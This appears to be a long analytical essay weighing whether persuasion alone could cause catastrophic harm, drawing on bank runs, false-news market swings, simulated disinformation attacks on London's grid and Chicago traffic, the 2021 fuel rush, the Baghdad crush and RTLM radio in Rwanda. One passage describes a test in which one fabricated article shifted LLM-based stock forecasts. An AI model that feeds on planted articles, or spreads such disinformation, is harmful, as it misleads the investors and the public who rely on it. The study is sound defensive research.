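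Metro Bank in Britain was somewhere between sound and weak in May 2019, when a rumour spread on WhatsApp that it was in trouble. Months earlier, it had admitted underestimating the risk of some of its loans. Customers queued at branches in west London, many of them to empty their safe deposit boxes, though emptying the boxes took no cash from the bank. Metro Bank denied the rumour and raised £375 million from investors within a week.

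False or baseless claims can therefore make thousands of people withdraw money within days. But all the banks that were basically sound survived, usually because someone with a lot of cash or authority stepped in. The Bulgarian case suggests that a rumour might do more damage in a country where one bank has just failed because of real problems and depositors can't tell which other banks share them.

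Even during a run, most depositors do not withdraw their money. *Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) examines the records of an Indian cooperative bank that faced a run in 2001 after fraud caused another local bank to fail. The cooperative bank had no direct exposure to the failed one. Depositors with uninsured balances were more likely to run, though insurance only reduced withdrawals and did not prevent them. Long-standing depositors and those who had borrowed from the bank were more likely to stay. People were also more likely to run if others in their social network had done so. Few of those who ran came back later.

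A persuader could use the same social ties that spread the Indian run, but the study suggests that thresholds vary widely among customers of the same bank. A message that frightens a new customer with a large balance may have no effect on someone who has banked there for 20 years.

### A survey about fake news and deposits

In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study that tried to measure the risk from AI directly. They showed 500 UK residents AI-generated content about banks and asked how likely they were to move their money. Of these, 33.6% answered "extremely likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely", in line with the results the Cyprus Mail reported. The study estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits.

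The survey's main weakness is that people were predicting what they would do. It is easy to tell a survey that you would move your savings, but moving them means choosing another bank and perhaps opening an account there. A worried customer could also check the news, phone a relative or see the bank's denial first. The sample size is a smaller problem. If the 500 were a random sample, the margin of error on the first figure would be only about four percentage points.

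Changing people's intentions generally changes their behaviour by a smaller amount. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour then changed by 0.36. The experiments mostly concerned matters such as health, so these results don't transfer directly to bank deposits, but they are a reason to discount the survey's figures.

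The advertising estimate has more steps that could go wrong. According to the Cyprus Mail, it combined average deposits, the price of adverts and estimates of how many people would see them. Suppose £10 of advertising reaches 1,000 customers of a bank who have £3,000 each. If a third of them move all their money, the bank loses £1 million in deposits. But if only 100 of them notice the advert and one in 100 of those moves her money, both of which are plausible, the bank loses £3,000, which is more than 300 times less.

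The estimate could also sometimes be too low, because multiplying deposits by viewers leaves out people who withdraw only because others have. At a bank close to its tipping point, a few hundred successful adverts might set off a much larger run. The survey is a reason to study the question, and the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, had already warned that generative AI could help people cause bank runs. But neither the survey nor the warning shows that an AI system can cause one.

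Rumours of a "digital apocalypse" in November 2026 might have offered some evidence about real behaviour. People predicted that a global cyberattack on 17 November would wipe out bank balances, citing an American emergency alert test planned for that day as proof. Before the 17th, several large American banks had trouble with their online services. Downdetector, which collects outage complaints, received more than 3,800 about Chase alone, according to Telegraf's *Цифровий апокаліпсис вже почався*, a Ukrainian news report.

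Telegraf describes an outage and an official debunking of the rumours, and it mentions no rise in withdrawals. This omission is only weak evidence that depositors ignored the rumours, because the article came out before 17 November and customers who can't log in can't transfer money online. There seems to be no good evidence that the rumours caused a run.

### Deposit insurance and emergency lending

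Governments have long known about bank runs and have built defences against them. Diamond discusses three: a bank can suspend withdrawals, the government can insure deposits, and the central bank can lend the bank cash so that it doesn't have to sell its assets.

In the example with 100 depositors, suspension prevents a run. The bank announces that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. Everyone else then knows they will get $1.81 if they wait, so nobody who can wait has a reason to run, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Real banks don't know how many customers will need money in a given week, though, and a bank that stops at 25 when 35 people need to pay their rent harms the other ten.

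Deposit insurance avoids this by promising to pay depositors however many of them withdraw. Governments are well placed to make that promise because they can raise taxes, while a private insurer might fail in a large panic. The promise can also calm people after a bank has closed. Latvia first used its deposit guarantee to pay the customers of Krajbanka. The payments went smoothly, and deposits in the country's banks were growing again within a month, according to the Bank of Latvia's *Financial Stability Report 2011* (2012). That growth came in the same month as the run on Swedbank, so the rumours did no lasting damage to the system.

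Deposit insurance does much less for large balances. Most households have less than the American limit of $250,000 in the bank, but nearly all the money at Silicon Valley Bank was uninsured. Insurance also works only if people know about it and trust it, and some of the insured depositors in Iyer and Puri's study withdrew their money anyway. An insured customer might reasonably worry about losing access to her account for a few days, even if she is certain to get her money back.

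Emergency lending can cover withdrawals of any size, but the central bank normally requires collateral, meaning assets it can keep if the borrowing bank does not repay. The borrowing bank must have this collateral ready, and Silicon Valley Bank could not pledge enough in time to meet the $100 billion of withdrawal requests on its last morning. The central bank can also decline to lend, so emergency lending reassures depositors less than a law that guarantees their money.

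When these defences fall short, governments can extend them. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, American regulators promised on 12 March 2023 to protect all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend other banks the full face value of their bonds, which were worth less on the market. First Republic Bank still failed on 1 May. The measures probably prevented other failures, but depositors could not have counted on them the week before.

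These defences make it much harder to cause a catastrophe by frightening ordinary savers. They would also help against software agents that moved deposits automatically, a different danger because nobody would need to be persuaded. But they are expensive: the insurance fund's expected loss on Silicon Valley Bank was $20 billion at first and $16.1 billion by May 2023, according to the Federal Reserve OIG. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains that insurance can also encourage banks to take more risk, because they know a bad bet won't frighten their depositors away. That extra risk may make the banking system more fragile when the protection runs out.

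### The cost of a banking crisis

The loss on Silicon Valley Bank and the loss from the hypothetical $20 billion failure are both catastrophic by the lowest published thresholds but not by the highest. A run could reach the highest thresholds only if it spread through much of a banking system.

Such crises do great harm outside the banks. Diamond explains that a bank facing a run has to call in loans, which forces the businesses that borrowed from it to cut production. He also cites Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who blamed the extent of the Great Depression on the Federal Reserve's failure to lend to banks. In 2010, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, compared studies of the cost of banking crises. The median estimate of the total loss was 63% of one year's economic output. For a country that produces $1 trillion a year, this would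 be $630 billion, which exceeds every financial threshold in the published frameworks.

That sum overstates the likely cost of a successful rumour, because much of the cost of a typical crisis would remain even if nobody had run. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2021), in *Banking Crises Without Panics*, studied 46 countries from 1870 to 2016 and found that large losses at banks were followed by less lending and lower output even when depositors did not panic. Panics made the damage worse, but they usually came after the banks had already lost a lot of money.

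A persuader who frightened the depositors of a healthy banking system would probably cause a short and expensive disruption, which the central bank could end by lending freely. The danger is greater when many banks have hidden losses and large uninsured deposits, as some American banks did in early 2023. In a run, banks that could have absorbed their losses over several years might fail immediately. A little persuasion could do very large damage in those conditions, but it would be hard to show that the banks would have survived without it.

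## Market panics, panic buying and other rushes

Share prices can collapse in much the same way as a bank. One difference is that a depositor gets her full dollar until the bank runs out of cash, whereas each seller in a falling market tends to get a little less than the one before. The falling price can then force other investors to sell, even if they have heard no rumour and think the shares are cheap.

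### How selling forces more selling

Leveraged investors, who bought their shares partly with borrowed money, are most at risk. Their lenders require the investor's own stake to be at least a set percentage of the holding's value. An investor whose stake falls below that minimum has to add cash or sell.

Suppose an investor owns $1,000 of shares, bought with $200 of their own money and $800 of borrowed money, and the lender requires the investor's stake to be at least 20% of the shares' value. If bad news then lowers the price by 5%, the shares are worth $950 and the investor's stake falls to $150, because the debt is still $800. A $150 stake is enough to support only $750 of shares, so the investor has to sell $200 worth, four times the $50 loss.

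If many investors are in the same position, their sales push the price down again. Suppose it falls another 1% for every $100 each of them sells.

| Price change | Value of shares | Debt | Own stake | Must now sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $800 | $200 | $0 |
| Down 5% (bad news) | $950 | $800 | $150 | $200 |
| Down 2% | $735 | $600 | $135 | $60 |
| Down 0.6% | $671 | $540 | $131 | $16 |
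| Down 0.16% | $654 | $524 | $130 | $4 |

The price settles about 7.7% below where it began, although the news alone lowered it by only 5%. If there were fewer buyers, and every $100 of sales lowered the price by 3% instead of 1%, the same news would lower the price by about 20%. Lenders can also deepen the fall by raising the minimum when markets become turbulent. A lender who raised it to 25% after the first fall would force the investor to sell $350 of shares instead of $200.

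Forced selling has contributed to several sudden market falls. On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 4% as investment products tied to market volatility unwound, according to *Change-point analysis* (2026). In August 2024, investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere hurried to close their positions. *ASRI* (2026), which proposes an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, found stress across several kinds of asset that month that did not become a systemic crisis.

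### Quoted value and lasting damage

Journalists often report how many billions a fall in the market "wiped out". This figure is the change in price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, although only a few of those shares were traded. If a company has a billion shares and the price drops from $100 to $99 for five minutes, $1 billion of quoted value disappears and comes back, while the company keeps the same factories and customers. If investors sold 100,000 shares at the lower price, they lost $100,000 and the buyers gained the same amount.

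A fall in prices causes lasting damage when it changes what happens outside the market. A company may be unable to raise money for a new plant, households may spend less because their savings have shrunk, or a lender may fail because its borrowers can't repay. Even a very large fall doesn't always do this. American shares lost more than 20% of their value, about half a trillion dollars, on 19 October 1987, but the next recession didn't begin until nearly three years later.

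Anyone who applies a financial threshold for catastrophe to a market panic should count the lasting damage rather than the temporary fall in quoted value. In 2013, a single false tweet caused a fall more than a hundred times the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, $1 billion, but it lasted only about five minutes.

### What false news has done to prices

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Users retweeted the message about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014). The Dow Jones index fell by 0.98%, and Newsday cited Reuters data showing that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion. The Jamaica Observer's *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet* (2013) reported that shares, bonds and oil were all back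 near their earlier prices by about 1:13 p.m. The main indexes ended the day higher.

A fake picture ten years later had an even smaller effect. On 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared an image, probably made with AI, of an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Kertscher noted in a fact-check that local authorities had denied the story within 20 minutes. Snopes was cautious about whether the image had caused the dip. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so a 0.3% fall comes to about $100 billion, much less than the $500 billion swing attributed to the image in a claim that PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) repeated.

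The largest of these swings was upwards. On 7 April 2025, shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs when a false headline claimed that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain (Roberts, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, 2025). The confusion lasted less than half an hour (Associated Press, *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*, 2025), and the index closed down 0.2% (Axios, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*, 2025).

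Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, put together a timeline of that morning:

- 8:30: A television host asks Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett about a 90-day pause, and Hassett gives a noncommittal answer.
- 10:09: Share prices begin to climb.
- 10:11: An account with about 700 followers on X, formerly Twitter, posts the false headline.
- 10:13: An account with 850,000 followers repeats it.
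- About 10:14: Presenters on the business channel CNBC mention the claim while trying to explain the rise.
- 10:33: CNBC reports that the White House has called the story "fake news".

Prices had started to rise before the first known post, so the posts can't have started the rally, though they may have prolonged it. The people behind the larger account told the *Wall Street Journal* that they believed the headline partly because the market was moving. This resembles an information cascade, since traders who bought on the rumour made it more credible to others. The rumour's original source is unknown, and it may have begun as an honest misunderstanding.

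The reaction would have been reasonable if the story had been true. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day tariff pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by about 9.5% that day. A false message can move prices about as much as a true one, but only until someone checks it, and claims about an explosion at a famous building or a decision by the White House are easy to check.

### A widely read argument about AI

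An argument about the future is harder to debunk than a fake photograph. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay written as if in June 2028. It imagined that AI agents had replaced so many office workers that unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 had fallen 38%. The essay stated clearly that this was a scenario, not a prediction. It soon had 24.4 million views on X, according to ForkLog.

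The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1% and a fund of software companies lost 4.8%, as The Edge Singapore reported. Several companies that the essay named fell much further than the index. DoorDash and American Express fell at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa fell at least 4%, according to Vlastelica and Ford in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most*.

However, investors had other reasons to sell. IBM fell the most, by 13%, but that same day Anthropic had announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Investors were also worried about tariffs, and the writer Nassim Taleb had warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Technology shares had been falling since Anthropic released a set of workplace tools on 30 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues*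 (2026).

The timing is also a little odd. The essay had been public for a day when the market opened on Monday, yet the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose (Sosnick, 2026, *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*). Investors may have needed time to read a long essay, or to see that others were selling because of it. On Tuesday the index regained nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss (Choe, 2026, *The AI love-hate trade roars*).

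The best evidence that the essay mattered is that shares in delivery and payment companies fell, even though those companies had no obvious connection to COBOL. Still, Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay may have partly caused the dip. Estimating how much of the dip the essay caused would require comparing the companies it named with similar companies it left out.

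Critics took longer to answer the essay than the White House had taken to deny a headline. Later that week, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and argued that a shortage of computing power would slow the replacement of workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Economists can dispute both points, and no official could settle the matter quickly. If persuasive writing ever causes a lasting fall in the market, that writing may well be more like this essay than like the Pentagon image.

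### Who was trading

Individual investors probably account for only about a fifth of American share trading. Investment funds, banks and trading firms do most of the rest, much of it by computer, so a fall in prices does not show that a crowd of ordinary people believed something.

Software probably did much of the trading in the shortest episodes. Some traders attributed the fall and rebound in 2013 to automatic trading, according to Daily Maverick. An analyst quoted in The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) thought that trading machines had picked up the false Pentagon story. In April 2025, many investors were using programs that scan headlines for signals to buy or sell, according to an NBC News report shared by Axios. Less than a year before the 2013 Associated Press hack, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that automated retweets and a fake story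 on a hacked news site would crash the market (Gandel, 2013).

Newer programs can be misled in more elaborate ways. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested forecasting systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One system forecast that Disney's shares would rise by an average of 1.4% over five days. The test then introduced a fake article about a $2.5 billion fine against the company. A single fake article was enough to change the systems' forecasts. Deceiving programs in this way is a real danger, but it differs from persuading people, and developers would need a separate test for it.

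*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) deals with a case closer to mass persuasion, in which AI systems that manage or advise on people's investments lead many customers to sell at once. Each customer might only press a button on a phone, which is an ordinary act. But a typical customer has little to sell. If a million people each sold $5,000 of shares on the same day, they would sell $5 billion in total, a small fraction of what American investors trade in a day. The sales could do more damage in a small market, or in a large one where leveraged funds were already close to their limits. In the second case, most of the selling would come from the funds, which have access to far more money than most people. A crash of that kind is therefore a weak counterexample to the means claim, even if ordinary people start it.

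### Trading halts and central-bank purchases

Stock exchanges can interrupt a panic by halting trading. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply late in the afternoon. A halt gives investors time to find out whether a story is true and to look for bargains. None of the false stories triggered a halt. The falls in 2013 and 2023 were far too small, and the rules don't cover rises like the one in April 2025.

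Trading halts do much less when the bad news is real. American exchanges stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and prices kept falling until the 23rd. A halt also doesn't reduce a leveraged investor's debts. It may even bring sales forward, because people who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts. On 4 January 2016, China introduced halts triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. On 7 January, trading ended for the day less than half an hour after the market opened, and regulators abandoned the system that evening.

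A central bank can break the cycle of forced sales by buying what the leveraged investors have to sell. British pension funds needed this kind of help in September 2022. They had borrowed against government bonds, and when the government announced large tax cuts, bond prices fell. The funds had to raise cash, so they sold bonds, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds over about two weeks. It bought only £19.3 billion, but this gave the funds enough time to reduce their borrowing.

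Central bank purchases work best when prices have fallen mainly because people have to sell. They can't make a failing company profitable or a bad loan good. Most central banks buy bonds, not shares, and one trying to bring down inflation will be reluctant to create money to buy anything. A country whose government and companies have borrowed in dollars has a further problem, since its central bank can't create dollars.

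### Simulated attacks on a power grid and a road network

A share price can recover as fast as it fell, but when an overloaded power line shuts down, people have no electricity until engineers restore it. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) asked whether false messages could overload a grid without any hacking. In their scenario, people receive a fake offer of cheap electricity in the evening, when demand is already highest, and move some of their usage to those hours.

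Raman and colleagues surveyed 5,124 people, recruited online, to estimate how many would act on a message offering a 50% discount on electricity for two hours. Participants saw the message and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and how likely they were to forward the message. Because people often overstate what they will do, the researchers tried three ways of turning the ratings into probabilities. A rating of 5 meant a 50% chance of acting under the method that gave the highest probabilities and a 12.5% chance under the one that gave the lowest.

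The study then simulated how the message would spread among a million people if 10%, 20% or 30% of them received it at first and could pass it on once. Depending on the assumptions, between 3.2% and 26.8% of the population changed their electricity use. The study compared these rates with its earlier simulations of how a wide range of rates would affect a model of Greater London's grid. Electric cars were an important part of the model because charging one takes more power than running any household appliance.

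In one simulation, 30% of people received the message and 15% of residents owned electric cars, and the resulting blackout affected between 5.6% and 100% of residents. This range is too wide to establish how likely a serious blackout is, but one could happen under some assumptions, particularly about how much spare capacity the grid has. In another simulation, 17% of people acted on the message and 20% owned electric cars. If each line could carry 10% more than its normal peak, 35.4% of consumers lost power. That share fell to 5.9% when lines could carry 15% more, and to 1.4% when they could carry 20% more.

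Data on London's distribution lines are not public, so Raman and colleagues assumed that the lines follow the roads. Their model also leaves out any response by the power companies, though Raman and colleagues argue that the usual responses might not help much. Real grids do cope with some very large surges. After England's World Cup semi-final in 1990, British demand jumped by about 2,800 megawatts as viewers switched on their kettles. But the grid's operators knew roughly when the match would end, and a surge spread across a country may not overload any one neighbourhood's lines.

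Waniek, Raman and colleagues used similar methods to study false traffic alerts in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (2021). Of 3,301 people who saw a text message about an accident, 89% rated their likelihood of taking another route at 6 or more out of 10. A fake shop sale was less convincing, with 50% of another 1,000 people giving a rating that high. Both figures measure intentions, which usually change more than behaviour does.

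They then simulated a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million journeys, in which false alerts persuaded drivers to avoid ten places. When 25% of drivers believed the alerts, about 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer. When 75% believed them, about 29,300 did, still only around 0.6% of the total. Some journeys became faster because other drivers had left the road. When 50% believed the alerts, 9.28% of drivers were delayed and 7.33% saved time.

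Traffic delays on this scale would be a nuisance but far from a catastrophe. If each of the 29,300 drivers lost three hours, valued at $30 an hour, the total cost would be about $2.6 million. This estimate leaves out shorter delays and any ambulances stuck in traffic, but the cost would have to be hundreds of times larger to reach even the lowest financial threshold. The simulated drivers also took the shortest route by distance, whereas many real drivers use navigation apps that route them around new congestion.

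Neither study observed anyone acting on a false message, and testing one on a real city would be dangerous. Together they show that such messages could cause harm if the studies' assumptions hold. The power-grid study is more worrying because a large blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating. The number of deaths would depend on how long the power stayed off as well as how many homes lost it.

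### The British fuel rush of 2021

In late September 2021, the oil company BP said it would have to close a few petrol stations because there were too few lorry drivers to supply them. British refineries and depots had plenty of fuel, but motorists across the country began to fill up early. By 26 September, the Petrol Retailers Association said between 50% and 90% of its members' pumps were dry in some areas. Soldiers began to deliver fuel on 4 October, and supplies soon recovered in most of the country.

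A rush like this can empty petrol stations even if nobody hoards. Suppose a typical driver uses 20 litres a week and refills a 50-litre tank when 10 litres are left. At any moment, the average car has 30 litres in it. If every driver fills up on the same day, each buys an average of 20 litres, so stations have to sell a week's worth of fuel in one day. Anyone who sees the queues then has a good reason to join them, even if she knows the country isn't short of fuel.

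A rush on petrol also has a natural limit that a bank run lacks, because a driver with a full tank can't buy much more and won't need to return for a couple of weeks. This helps explain why the shortage was brief. Ordinary acts were enough to cause it, but the harm was not catastrophic. It is also doubtful that persuasion made the difference, because BP's warning was true and ministers were urging people to buy as usual. A similar rush during a war or natural disaster could be much more dangerous, since people might be unable to evacuate and ambulances might run out of fuel.

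### The Baghdad bridge crush of 2005

Even an act as simple as running can be deadly in a crowd. On 31 August 2005, huge numbers of Shia pilgrims were walking to a shrine in northern Baghdad. Mortar fire had already killed several people near the shrine that morning. On a bridge over the Tigris, a rumour spread that a suicide bomber was in the crowd, and people began to run. More than 950 people died. Many suffocated in the crush, while others drowned after jumping or falling into the river.

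The pilgrims caused these deaths just by running, without any special means. The bridge was already packed and concrete barriers restricted the way off it, but these were existing weaknesses, like those that make a bank vulnerable to a run. The death toll is far above the lowest published threshold of 50 deaths, but below the "thousands" that other frameworks require.

Word that there was no bomber would probably have come too late. In a dense crowd, people can lose control of their own movements, and those at the back can't see that those in front are falling, so someone who realised that there was no bomber might still have been unable to stop. The false tariff headline did little harm because investors could reverse their trades within minutes.

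The rumour's importance is harder to judge. Iraq's interior minister said someone had deliberately pointed at another man and claimed he was carrying explosives, but it isn't clear that this was ever established. The pilgrims also had good reason to believe the rumour, given the mortar attack and the frequent bombings in the city that year. And crowds this dense can become deadly without a rumour or any other false claim. In Seoul in 2022, 159 people died after Halloween crowds packed a narrow alley. At Mina, near Mecca, a crush during the 2015 pilgrimage killed more than 2,400 people by the Associated Press's count, enough to meet the thresholds that require thousands of deaths.

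## Mob violence

Members of a mob, unlike the pilgrims on the bridge in Baghdad, often intend to kill, and they can do it with tools that most households already own. If persuasion alone could turn large numbers of ordinary people into killers, the means claim would be false. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda looks like such a case, because neighbours killed neighbours with machetes while a radio station urged them on.

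### Who killed in Rwanda, and with what

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10%. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army of mostly Tutsi refugees, had invaded in 1990. On 6 April 1994, attackers shot down the plane carrying the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and Hutu extremists took over the government within days. Over roughly the next 100 days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi. Some estimates reach a million, and the total is still disputed, as Verpoorten explains in *How Many Died in Rwanda?* The killing ended in July, when the rebels defeated the government's army.

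In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (2004), the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that around 200,000 people took part. He counted anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure civilians, including people who struck nobody. He interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed, and asked how many people were in their attack and how many localities the attackers came from. The groups averaged 116 members. He used the answers to estimate the number of attackers in a typical *cellule*, the smallest administrative unit, and scaled that up to the country's roughly 6,300 *cellules*.

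Most of the weapons were ordinary. According to a Rwandan government study whose accuracy Straus could not verify, 37.9% of victims died by machete, 16.8% by club and 14.8% by firearm. If 500,000 people died, these percentages imply that attackers killed more than 270,000 of them with machetes and clubs, far above every published threshold for a catastrophe.

These percentages understate how much the guns mattered. Many victims died in large massacres at churches, schools and government buildings where they had gathered for safety, and the attackers often included soldiers or paramilitaries with rifles and grenades. One such man could kill ten or more people in an attack, then move on to the next town. By contrast, Human Rights Watch described groups with weapons such as sharpened bamboo who together killed one person. Guns could also make machete attacks deadlier, because people sheltering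 in a church might hold off a crowd with stones but not a crowd with soldiers in front.

The state organised much of the rest. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes most of the killing to two state-sponsored militias and their paramilitary wings. They had members in villages across the country, handed out weapons and set up roadblocks. The men at the roadblocks could identify Tutsi because government identity cards recorded each person's ethnic group. Local officials held meetings to recruit more attackers. Militias and soldiers also killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide, so some of those who joined in did so under threat.

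The timing of the violence also suggests that the authorities made a difference. People in Maraba, in the south, had owned machetes all along, but the killing there began almost two weeks after the president's death and only a day after his successor visited. Within four days, most of the local Tutsi were dead, according to research by Omar McDoom that Danning describes in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018).

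### What the radio station added

Hutu hardliners founded the radio station RTLM in Rwanda in 1993. It attracted listeners with popular music and gossip, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and claimed that they were plotting to take over the country. During the genocide, its presenters called for Tutsi to be exterminated and sometimes broadcast the names of people to attack. An international court later convicted two of the station's founders.

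It is hard to measure how many people killed because of these broadcasts. The station's owners probably put their transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience, so simply comparing places with and without reception could be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills, whose locations have nothing to do with how much villagers hate their neighbours. Two villages can be at the same height and the same distance from a transmitter, yet only one gets a signal because a hill blocks it from reaching the other.

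He used mapping software to predict the signal in squares 90 metres across, and calculated how much of each village RTLM reached. He then compared 1,065 villages with others in the same commune, or district, adjusting for distance from the transmitter, altitude and similar differences. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violent crimes in each village. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, which he calls militia violence, and 433,000 for individual violence.

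Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that a village with full RTLM reception had 62% to 69% more people prosecuted than one with none. Few villages had close to full reception, so the national effect was smaller. He attributes about 10% of participation to RTLM, or 51,000 of the people prosecuted. The number would be smaller if many of the accused were innocent. Straus estimates that there were 200,000 perpetrators, and 10% of that is 20,000 people.

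RTLM accounted for an estimated 29% of militia violence, or 22,000 participants, but only 6.5% of individual violence. More people in a village joined militia attacks when more people within 10 kilometres could hear the station, whether or not the village itself had a signal. This spillover accounted for about 16,000 of the 22,000 participants. It disappeared beyond 10 kilometres, and there was no sign of it in individual violence.

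The spillover is the kind of feedback Granovetter described in riots, although here the militias contributed to it. One killer recalled reinforcements arriving in vehicles from the surrounding area to lead the bigger operations. Militia violence also seemed to increase sharply only once most of a village had reception. That could indicate a tipping point, but the estimates are too imprecise to locate it.

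Yanagizawa-Drott checked these results in two ways. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a state station with much less extreme broadcasts, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so radio reception alone was probably not the cause. A household survey also showed more deaths among the children of women in villages with better RTLM reception, and the increase was mainly among sons. This fits the genocide, in which the killers targeted males more often.

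RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths if deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative. Even a tenth of that number would meet the thresholds that require thousands of deaths, so persuasion by radio may well have made a catastrophic difference. But the government was already running a campaign of killing, and the study cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done under a government that tried to stop them.

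### Objections to the radio estimate

Some popular accounts go much further and call the radio the main cause of the genocide. Straus rejects this view in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, condensed from a 2007 article, because RTLM did not reach the whole country, most of the killing happened before the most extreme broadcasts he could find, and most killers did not blame the radio.

The interviews are his best evidence. About 85% of the perpetrators said the radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their most important reason. Most said that an official, another prominent person or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. These answers are more believable because a prisoner looking for an excuse could easily have blamed the radio. However, a man whose recruiter had been listening to RTLM could truthfully say that the radio had not persuaded him. The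 minority who did blame the radio tended to have committed more violence and were more often leaders.

His evidence about timing is weaker. Straus had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, and only four were definitely from April, when most of the killing happened. *Studying "Radio Machete"* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019) criticises his reliance on such a small translated sample. McDoom used a larger collection, but it covered only 55 of the station's 361 days on air. Inflammatory broadcasts from April may be missing.

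Sources also disagree about the station's range. A witness at the founders' trial said that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, but Yanagizawa-Drott used figures from the government's broadcasting agency, which put the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. Even in his data, only about a fifth of the population had reception, so both researchers agree that most Rwandans could not pick up RTLM at home.

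Their conclusions are closer than they first appear. Straus thinks the radio had a "marginal but real impact" by encouraging hardliners and showing who was in power. A tenth of the participants could reasonably be called marginal, though it would still be tens of thousands of people. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* pointed out in 2011 that an early version of the hills study could not disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Straus reached much the same conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

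Danning challenges the hills study, arguing that radio reception in a village is a poor guide to how many of its people listened. Farmers may have carried radios up to their fields, where the signal was better, and neighbours may have gathered wherever they could hear the news. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then came down to tell people what he had heard.

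This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than their reception would predict, and comparing them would understate the radio's influence. The error would exaggerate that influence only if it was itself related to violence. Danning suggests this could have happened because terrain may have affected where people chose to live, but he does not show that it did.

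He also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps to predict its violence. The model correctly picked the more violent of two random villages 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it. The test shows that RTLM explains little of why some villages were more violent than others, and it is a reason to treat the 10% figure with caution. FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, Danning's own summary of his article, goes too far in concluding from the test that reception is unlikely to have caused violence, because a cause can be a poor predictor. Tiredness, for example, causes car crashes, but knowing which of two drivers slept badly barely helps to predict which one will crash this year.

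Danning also cites Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. Her comparison lacks the main advantage of the hills study, which compared villages within the same commune. It could also miss a real effect, because reception was better in the north, where there were fewer Tutsi to attack and where the rebels advanced first.

Danning worked for FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech, so he had a stake in the answer. But he published his data and code, and Yanagizawa-Drott had shared his own, so other researchers can check both. RTLM probably increased participation, especially in the militias, but the size of the increase remains quite uncertain.

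### What a broadcast changes

A broadcast can affect what people do without changing what they privately believe. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) tested this in Rwanda a decade after the genocide. She randomly assigned communities to listen for a year to either a radio soap opera designed to reduce prejudice and violence or one about health. The communities included genocide survivors and prisoners who had taken part in the killing.

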